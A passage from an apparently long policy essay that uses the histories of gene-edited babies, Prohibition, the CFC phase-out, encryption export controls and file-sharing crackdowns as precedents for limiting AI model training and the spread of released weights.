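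Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since, probably in part because scientists feared punishment. In a column reposted in 2026 by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing, a journalist described hearing from scientists who privately favoured embryo editing. Most were too timid to say so in public, and the journalist thought they had in mind what happened to He Jiankui. Their silence suggests that the ban still deterred people after He had broken it, but also that scientists agree less than they appear to.

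No second team has openly produced edited babies, but one might have done so in secret. The world learned of the twins when He Jiankui chose to announce them. An edited child looks like any other, so a discreet clinic with willing parents might escape notice.

A single breach also did limited damage to this ban. Edited people may pass their altered genes to their children, but that takes decades, and the next doctor who wants an edited baby must still edit another embryo and find another mother. Copying a leaked AI model takes no such effort, so the ban's survival is more encouraging for limits on building new AI systems than for attempts to contain released ones.

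### Start-ups and new laws

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company, the Manhattan Project, the first to announce publicly that it planned to work toward gene-edited babies. It became Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its technology on cells in New York. Two other American start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have shown interest in editing embryos.

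Tie's reasoning resembles the argument from availability. She has spoken of "the fantasy of waiting for global consensus, which will not arrive", reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. The headline of a Guardian interview with her quotes another of her claims, "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman 2026).

Japan tightened its law in July 2026, when parliament made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit a plan to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The Guardian (2026) counted 70 countries with laws against heritable editing and none that allowed it. That leaves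 many countries with no specific law, and a company could look for one of them.

Some companies are already looking abroad, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of another biotech company, told a meeting in California that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for cell and gene therapy think it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. In the United States, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal rules (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). Congress could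 also end the American ban by leaving the rider out of a spending bill.

### A ban on use while the tool improves

These laws forbid a use of gene editing but don't stop researchers from improving the technique. On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a study of base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in human embryos not meant for pregnancy. The edited embryos had no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions, but most were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same DNA. This is a serious obstacle because a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implanting an embryo and may miss the faulty ones.

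Egli's team called clinical use premature. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag". She thinks the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such work in American academic laboratories. Egli rejects her suggestion that the work opens the way to enhancing children, because the method proved toxic to some embryos and nobody could justify that harm without a medical need.

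Each advance of this kind weakens the safety argument for the ban. The organisers of a 2023 summit in London restated their opposition because nobody had shown that the technique was safe and effective, and because society had not finished debating it. Better editing could remove the safety objection within years. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" while people discussed whether the moratorium should become permanent. He thought those discussions had a long way to go.

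Heritable editing could therefore move from a pause to regulated use, as gene splicing did. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before the technology reaches clinics. Hurlbut's worry would remain even if editing became safe. He expects many parents to use it reluctantly, because other parents do or because their children would otherwise face discrimination.

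Editing tools are now cheap and widely held, unlike gene splicing in 1974. In 2024 Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A blog essay, *Human Possibilities*, argues that because the methods are public and the field is global, a ban in some countries mostly moves the work to others. Nobody could now remove CRISPR from the world's laboratories. But a pregnancy with an edited embryo also requires eggs, a fertility clinic and licensed doctors, which the law can regulate. Patents also help a little, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for germline modification.

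Few people have so far had a strong reason to evade the ban. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would need editing instead. Berry accepts this and concludes that germline editing is "only for enhancement". Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing. If it could, far more parents would want it, and the ban would face a kind of pressure it has not faced so far.

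## Alcohol and ozone-destroying chemicals: two bans on products already in wide use

When Prohibition, the American ban on alcoholic drink, began in 1920, demand for alcohol was strong. Consumption per person had risen by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, according to *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, an essay by the historian Jack Blocker in Skeptic. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that destroy ozone, were just as well established when governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Manufacturers worldwide used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The CFC ban shows that a useful product can be withdrawn even after it is in wide use. The United States repealed Prohibition after almost 14 years, but governments kept tightening the limits on CFCs, and legal production for most uses has ended.

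### What Prohibition forbade

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution outlawed the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating liquors" as drinks, but left drinking itself legal. The enforcement law, the *Volstead Act* (1920), covered anything with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol. This shocked brewers, who had expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal, and surprised many voters who had wanted to close saloons without giving up their own drinks.

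The act had large exemptions. People could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests, and officers could not get a warrant to search a private dwelling unless somebody sold liquor there or ran a business in part of it. A doctor could prescribe up to a pint of spirits every ten days. Clergy could obtain wine for religious rites, and factories could use industrial alcohol. The act also tried to restrict know-how by making it illegal to advertise or sell a recipe intended for unlawful production.

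The ban quickly destroyed the legal industry. In 1916, 1,300 breweries were selling full-strength beer, and within a decade none was doing so lawfully. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of those that remained made little except industrial alcohol. Blocker points out that governments have often helped to create industries but have very rarely shut one down so decisively.

### Kitchens, stills and motor boats

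Other producers soon replaced the legal ones. In 1929 President Hoover appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to find out why the law was so hard to enforce. "Few things are more easily made than alcohol," the commission wrote in *Enforcement*, part of its 1931 report. Officials seized 2,375 stills in 1913. Federal and state officers seized more than twelve times as many in 1929, yet at least as many stills seemed to be running afterwards. The larger operators treated seizures as a business cost. They paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the workers on release.

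Smugglers brought whisky from Canada by car, train and boat, and rum from the West Indies. The commission estimated that a smuggling organisation could make a profit if one boatload in five got through. When officers worked together to close the river crossings at Detroit, smugglers moved to other points on the border.

The raw materials for alcohol were legal and had other uses. Output of corn sugar, most of which apparently went into illicit whisky, grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929. Grape growers sold fruit and concentrate for home wine. The *Volstead Act* allowed households to make "non-intoxicating" fruit juice. The government largely stopped interfering with home winemaking after some courts left juries to decide in each case whether the wine was intoxicating. Prohibition therefore gave many otherwise law-abiding farmers and manufacturers a financial reason to oppose strict enforcement.

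According to *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991), gangsters controlled much of the trade in Chicago and a few other cities, but small suppliers produced and distributed most of the country's illegal alcohol. Some were families with a still in the basement or fishermen who brought back a load from Canada. Levine and Reinarman write that Prohibition "decentralized and democratized" the business. Arresting a gang leader could do little to reduce a supply spread among so many people.

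Industrial alcohol was easier to control. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies held permits to make it, in about fifty plants, and the government set each plant a yearly quota. Manufacturers added chemicals to make the alcohol undrinkable, but a skilled chemist could usually remove them. Large quantities still reached the illegal market, mostly diverted after the alcohol had left the distilleries. The Director of Prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons were diverted in the year to June 1930, and a statistician put the figure at 15 million. The commission still thought this source was much smaller than it had been in 1926, partly because of better permits and partly because illicit distillers had found cheaper methods. It was far more pessimistic about home production, where it accepted the "virtual abandonment" of effective enforcement.

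The government had also spent little on enforcing the ban. Fewer than half the states paid for any enforcement of their own, and many federal agents were poorly paid, badly trained and open to bribes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023). With more money, agents would probably have caught more smugglers, but they would have had less effect on home brewing unless Americans had accepted searches of their homes.

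### How much Americans drank

Nobody kept sales figures for illegal liquor. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* therefore estimates drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime that tend to rise and fall with it, such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. It uses the years with reliable sales records to measure how closely each series follows consumption, then applies that relationship to the years without records. The paper found that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then climbed back to about 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. It was almost the same just after repeal.

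Each of these indicators can mislead. Stricter policing raises arrests even if nobody drinks more, and poisonous bootleg liquor can kill people who drink no more than before. Cirrhosis usually develops over years, so the cirrhosis death rate partly reflects past drinking.

The figures Levine and Reinarman collected, which draw on a 1932 study by the economist Clark Warburton, show a similar level for the later years and a change in what people drank. The amounts are in US gallons of pure alcohol a year per person aged 15 or over.

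| Year | Beer | Spirits | Wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 1915 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Beer accounts for the whole fall. It is bulky, spoils quickly and needs large tanks. A gallon of spirits can hold up to 15 times as much alcohol and is much easier to hide, so smugglers and distillers had good reason to favour spirits.

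A fall in drinking during Prohibition does not prove that Prohibition caused it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) reports an average cirrhosis death rate of 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low by 1919, before the constitutional ban began. Wartime restrictions, higher taxes and state laws may have contributed, although state prohibitions seem to have had little effect on cirrhosis. After allowing for other influences, the paper estimates that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis deaths by only about 10 to 20 per cent, compared with earlier suggestions of as much as 50 per cent.

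Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, had been even more sceptical, concluding that prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation he offered was that bootleggers escaped taxes and regulation, so they could sell liquor without raising prices much. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the prohibition laws of 1900 to 1920 significantly reduced deaths, after accounting for when each state began enforcement and which counties were already dry.

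VoxEU's *Legalise it*, by the economists Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, estimates that consumption per person fell even further, by 63 per cent between 1910 and 1934, the first full year after repeal. By its figures, consumption did not recover until 1973. Those figures come from legal sales, however, and people were still buying illegal liquor in 1934. By then the Depression had also left many families with less to spend. The evidence fits a sharp early fall followed by a partial recovery, but how much of the fall the ban caused remains uncertain.

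### Repeal and licensing

The Depression did more to end Prohibition than widespread evasion did. Blocker notes that evasion was already common in 1928, when Americans elected Hoover, who supported the ban. By 1932, voters wanted jobs and governments needed tax revenue. Federal revenue from taxes on spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. Levine and Reinarman place more emphasis on wealthy former supporters such as John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had come to fear that open contempt for Prohibition would spread to other laws, including those protecting property.

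Congress legalised beer with 3.2 per cent alcohol in the spring of 1933, and the Twenty-First Amendment repealed the ban that December. States remained free to prohibit alcohol, and about a tenth of American counties still forbid its sale. Blocker thinks a milder law allowing some drink might have satisfied the economic demands of 1933 while keeping the most dangerous kinds of alcohol under control.

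Most states replaced the ban with detailed regulation, following a report that Rockefeller had sponsored. The report recommended a state monopoly on selling stronger drink by the bottle, because private sellers would always want to sell more. About 15 states copied the model law for this monopoly almost word for word. Others licensed private sellers and controlled their opening hours, locations and even their furniture. By the end of the 1930s four corporations made roughly four-fifths of American spirits, and regulators liked having so few firms to deal with. Most bars obeyed the rules because a licence was valuable and the state could take it away. Repeal had given regulators back a point at which they could control the supply of alcohol, which they had lost under the ban.

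This is good evidence for reform, but the comparison depends on why drinking was low in the 1930s. Levine and Reinarman argue that regulation held consumption down almost as well as Prohibition had, without the same side effects. Britain and Australia also reduced drinking without a ban. Blocker replies that Prohibition had taught many Americans to drink little or nothing, so it deserves some of the credit given to regulation. In a 1939 poll, 42 per cent of respondents said they did not drink at all.

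Repeal had both good and bad effects on health. Jacks and his co-authors attribute about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year to repeal, possibly because some women drank more during pregnancy. They also estimate that after repeal, cities had about 3,400 fewer deaths a year from homicide and accidents, including poisoning. A reformist can reasonably prefer licensing on balance, even though it did some harm.

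### A warning about the ozone layer

CFCs entered use around 1930 as safer refrigerants. They were neither toxic nor flammable in normal use, unlike the gases in many earlier refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs to push liquids out of spray cans, make foam and clean electronic parts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal *Nature* why the stability of CFCs was dangerous. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it in another reaction and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn and skin cancer, so losing it would harm people and other living things.

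The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans within a few years, before anyone had observed a clear loss of ozone. Consumers could switch easily to pumps or other propellants. World production of CFCs fell, then rose again as other uses grew. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third. Existing theories had not predicted such a severe loss. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still working out whether CFCs had caused this "ozone hole". Two weeks later, researchers announced strong evidence from aircraft measurements that CFCs were the cause.

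### The Montreal Protocol

The first version of the protocol required richer countries only to halve their CFC consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. As the evidence grew stronger and companies found alternatives, governments replaced this cut with a complete phase-out and then brought the date forward.

| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in richer countries, compared with 1986 |
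|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 per cent cut from 1993, 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut from 1995, 85 per cent cut from 1997, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut from 1994, phase-out by 1996 |

Poorer countries had extra time, until 2010, to finish. The treaty let governments tighten existing limits without ratifying a new agreement each time, and it allowed exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until alternatives were ready. Manufacturers knew years in advance when their market would close. People could keep refrigerators that already contained CFCs, and most owners could wait to replace their equipment until it wore out.

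The protocol also addressed the fear that others would keep making and selling CFCs. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later rules restricted exports to those countries and trade in products containing the chemicals. A manufacturer who moved to a non-member country to escape the ban would therefore lose many customers. But trade penalties alone could have looked like a way for rich countries to keep poorer ones from having refrigerators. China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since spent several billion dollars.

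Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Programme says countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In 2022, scientists conducting an assessment for the protocol expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs are still in the air and still leaking from old equipment and foam.

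The replacements for CFCs also caused problems. Some of the early ones, called HCFCs, damage ozone too, though less than CFCs do, and governments are phasing them out. Others, called HFCs, don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty, with a timetable for reducing them.

### The missing CFC-11

The treaty's hardest test came after production was supposed to have stopped. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere. If scientists know how much is in the air and how fast it breaks down, they can estimate emissions from the yearly change:

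change in the amount in the air = new emissions − amount destroyed

After 2012, the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast as before. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Faster leaks from old foam or changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. A widening gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and other measurements suggested it was in eastern Asia.

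The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and several told it that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest with confidence.

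Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Two studies published in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had dropped back to their earlier level and that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Outsiders took several years to notice the cheating in the data, but detecting it did not depend on the cheaters' own reports, and the response reversed most of the damage to the phase-out.

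### Why the results differed

Part of the difference is that CFCs had far fewer makers than alcohol. A few chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the total. Governments could negotiate with these companies and inspect their plants, whereas anyone with sugar, yeast and a container could make alcohol. The Chinese case shows that small producers can make CFC-11 too, but they need industrial chemicals and equipment, and enough foam factories willing to buy the gas.

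Demand for the two products differed even more. People who buy a refrigerator want cold food and usually do not care which gas is inside, so a substitute can satisfy them completely. Many drinkers wanted alcohol itself, and the weak "near beer" that remained legal did not satisfy them. DuPont fought regulation for years, but it could expect to sell the new refrigerants, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The brewers had no comparable product to switch to. CFC users also cheated when substitutes cost more. In the 1990s, smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States for owners of older car air conditioners, who would otherwise have had to pay to convert them.

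Violations of the CFC ban are also easier to detect than violations of the alcohol ban, because escaped CFC-11 builds up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it from a remote mountaintop. Illegal alcohol leaves no such record, and proving that it exists may require searching somebody's home. AI has no equivalent of a global air sample, so inspectors would have to rely on signs such as chip purchases, electricity use and the testimony of employees.

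### What the two bans say about availability

Prohibition supports the argument from availability in one respect, which is that a ban on sales will not eliminate a product once millions of people want it and can make it at home. But a ban can still reduce use and put the large legal companies out of business. That may be enough if the main concern is how much a technology is used overall. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe that a single user could cause, because the most determined users are also the most likely to find a supply.

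The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can withdraw a useful technology after mass adoption. They removed CFCs from almost every new product even though the recipe was public and hundreds of millions of people already owned something that contained them. But damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a phase-out that is 99 per cent complete solves most of the problem. By contrast, an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic would be dangerous even if 99 per cent of its copies were gone.

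A ban on a physical product gets easier to enforce over time, because the remaining stock shrinks once production ends. People drink the alcohol, and CFCs leak out of old refrigerators and eventually break down in the atmosphere. A model's weights do not wear out, so a phase-out like the Montreal Protocol's would leave released weights available even after every AI company had stopped publishing new ones.

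This difference matters less for limiting the use of existing models and the training of new ones. The chips that run a model wear out, although small models need so few chips that this would restrain their use only weakly. An old model may also become less useful as software, security measures and public knowledge change around it. Training a much stronger model is more like making a new batch of CFCs than copying a file. Governments could lower the permitted size of training runs on announced dates while developers improved narrower or safer substitutes. CFC limits could start loose because each year's production added only a little to the damage, but training limits would have to start strict because a single run might produce the system that the ban was meant to prevent.

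## Encryption and file sharing: attempts to stop software that anyone can copy

Computer programs and songs, like model weights, cost almost nothing to copy, so the closest precedents for downloadable AI models are the attempts to stop encryption software and file sharing. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, and from 1999 the music and film industries tried to stop people from swapping copyrighted songs and films. Neither the government nor the industries recovered the copies that had already spread, but their restrictions affected how many people used them.

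### PGP and the export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a government licence to export it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted other countries to keep using codes it could break, and the FBI worried about losing wiretaps at home. A 1991 Senate bill declared that makers of communications systems should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it.

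The bill alarmed Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, who hurried to release a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Each user has a public key to hand out and a private key to keep secret. PGP scrambles a message with a new random key, then scrambles that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's private key can unscramble the random key and so unlock the message. This lets strangers write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a password.

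Zimmermann gave PGP to friends, and it went onto the internet on 6 June 1991. Engineers then volunteered to improve it, Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). Version 2.0, released in September 1992, had much better cryptography and came in ten foreign languages. Its users could vouch for one another's keys, so the system did not depend on a central office that a government could close.

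Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993, and a federal grand jury investigated him. Officials read the export rules to mean that merely posting encryption software online counted as exporting it, according to Reason's *Technology* (1994). In 1995, according to BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, an article from a consultancy, he arranged for MIT Press to print the program's source code as a book and then applied for a licence to export it. American free-speech law made it hard for officials to ban a book, but if they allowed its export, they would struggle to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, in a letter that Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, published in *News Release* (1996).

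According to *Phil Zimmermann* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2002), PGP became the world's most widely used email encryption program without funding, paid staff or a company behind it. Prosecutors threatened Zimmermann for three years, but volunteers abroad kept working on the program.

The export rules had more effect on companies. For much of the 1990s, exporters could easily get permission only for products with keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, roughly a trillion, and a code-breaker can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key is far beyond any such search. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. American firms either sold foreigners a weaker version of their software or weakened it for everyone.

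The rules therefore delayed strong encryption for millions of people who used whatever came with their computer, but barely hindered anyone who looked for it. They also did some lasting damage, because many programs kept their support for the old export codes. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using those codes.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption but let the police listen in through a system called key escrow. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that at the start of each encrypted conversation, the chip sent a copy of its key, locked with another key known to the government. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock that copy, and would release their halves to investigators with legal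 authority for a wiretap.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could make the access data useless to the police while both phones still worked normally. The receiving chip checked that the data was genuine using a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random data until some of it passed. This took under an hour on the equipment Blaze tested. NIST, the federal standards agency, replied that government researchers had recognised this possibility and accepted it because defeating police access this way took so much trouble.

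Few callers would have bothered, as NIST said. But the people the police most wanted to hear had the most reason to, and because the scheme was voluntary, they could more easily use PGP or another product instead. Hardly anyone outside government bought a Clipper phone. Unlike the replacements for CFCs, Clipper was a poor substitute, because people bought encrypted phones for privacy and Clipper protected it less well than its rivals.

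### Bernstein and the new rules of 2000

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one in May 1999, finding that the export rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication. The ruling is a weak precedent, though people often cite it as proof that American law treats code as speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the appeal. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

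That same month another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, though it did not strike down the rules. Neither court considered anything like a model's weights. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas a computer produces weights that nobody can read that way.

In 1996 the government had already moved most encryption from the arms export rules to those for "dual use" goods, which have both civil and military uses (Hecker's *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (1999)). The decisive change came when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell products with keys of any length to private customers in almost every country, usually after a single technical review. People who published encryption source code freely had only to tell the bureau in writing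 where to find it, a condition Hecker examined in *Analysis of Proposed Changes to U.S. Encryption Export Regulations*. In October the bureau abolished a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and several other countries, and let exporters sell to governments there on the same terms as to anyone else.

The government retreated partly because encryption was already available abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, so the rules were costing American firms sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. The firms lobbied hard against the rules, and online shopping needed strong encryption to protect card numbers. Zimmermann's volunteers had shown that the software would spread, but businesses had much more influence over Congress.

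### What remained of control

The 2000 rules kept export restrictions on countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. But the main dispute moved from the software to the companies that run popular services, because most people use whatever protection those services turn on. PGP had been free for 25 years when WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption in 2016, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The change covered more than a billion people, most of whom had never handled an encryption key.

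Also in 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped its demand after paying someone else to unlock the phone. Early in 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted data on its servers. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest cloud encryption from British users, and later reports described a narrower British order. In the European Union, a 2022 proposal would have let authorities require messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, even in encrypted conversations. National governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position in November 2025, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026.

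The British order reduced protection for many people, who lost an option they could have switched on in their phone's settings, but it did not stop a careful criminal from installing another program. The risk of such access also became clearer in 2024, when American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people at risk to use encrypted messaging apps, a kind of software that earlier officials had tried to contain.

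### From Napster to networks with no centre

Courts were able to stop Napster, an early file-sharing system, because it relied on the company's servers. Napster launched in 1999 and let people copy songs directly from one another's computers, but its servers kept the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 the courts ordered Napster to keep infringing songs off its system. Napster could not do this reliably, so it shut down that July. The songs were still on users' hard drives, but without the index people could no longer find one another through Napster.

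Programmers were already removing the weak point, the central index. In March 2000 two employees of a company owned by AOL released Gnutella, a program that instead passed each search from one user's computer to the next. AOL took it down within about a day, but by then people had downloaded it, and other programmers worked out how it communicated and wrote compatible versions. BitTorrent, another system, split large files into pieces, and users uploaded the pieces they had while downloading the rest.

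The film and music companies then sued the firms distributing such software. One of them, Grokster, won in the lower courts because its program also had lawful uses and it kept no index for policing its users. In 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these facts were not a sufficient defense. Anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for infringement by its users. The evidence against Grokster included its efforts to attract former Napster users. Grokster closed that November, but copies of its program stayed on people's computers and other file-sharing networks kept running.

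The Grokster ruling drove out some of the companies that had made file sharing easy, but it did not make the technology illegal. A firm could avoid the same liability by not encouraging piracy, and a volunteer with no business had little to lose. Film piracy also came to depend on new central services. Most people found BitTorrent files through a few large websites such as The Pirate Bay, or downloaded films from "cyberlockers", companies that store users' files on their own servers.

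### Closing and blocking websites

Megaupload was one of the largest cyberlockers, with about 25 million gigabytes of files, when the US Department of Justice seized its servers on 19 January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) studied digital sales and rentals of films from major Hollywood studios in 12 countries. Because no one could observe what would have happened without the closure, the study compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with those where it had not. In the month before the closure, nearly 17 per cent of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with just under 2 per cent of Americans. If the closure increased sales, they should have risen more in Spain than in the United States.

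Their basic equation, slightly simplified, is

ln(sales) = country effect + week effect + β × (Megaupload's share of internet users) × (1 after the closure, 0 before)

The number β measures how much more sales grew where Megaupload had been popular. In the versions that allowed for each country's existing trend, β was roughly 2.5 to 3.3. Even the lowest value implies about 5 per cent more sales in the United States and about 50 per cent more in Spain, which started from a far smaller market. Across all 12 countries, revenue from digital sales and rentals was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher in the 18 weeks after the shutdown than it would otherwise have been. The same test a year later showed no such pattern, so the usual January changes in sales probably don't explain the increase.

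The extra purchases were few compared with the number of Megaupload users, most of whom apparently did not become buyers. Eighteen weeks is too short to show whether people later returned to piracy. Several other cyberlockers changed their practices after the raid, so the estimate also includes the effect of those changes.

Closing kino.to, a German streaming site, in June 2011 achieved much less. The site had 79 per cent of the German market for unlicensed streaming, but it mostly listed links to films stored elsewhere. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, followed the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 in each of three other countries. Visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5 per cent in Germany relative to the other countries, and there was little sign that people turned to legal services. Within six months, one existing rival and one new site each held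 about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. News coverage of the closure even increased piracy among people who had never used kino.to. Those who clicked on articles about it visited piracy sites about 35 per cent more, mainly after reading articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers had nothing to fear from the law.

British courts ordered internet providers to stop their customers from reaching piracy websites, though the sites themselves stayed online. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of these orders. A block hardly affects someone who never visited the site, so if heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than light users did, the block was probably the cause. The VPNs in the table below are services that get around a block by hiding a user's location.

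| Date | Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose for other BitTorrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell for cyberlockers, no sign of a fall for BitTorrent sites | Rose | Rose |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | No clear change | Rose |

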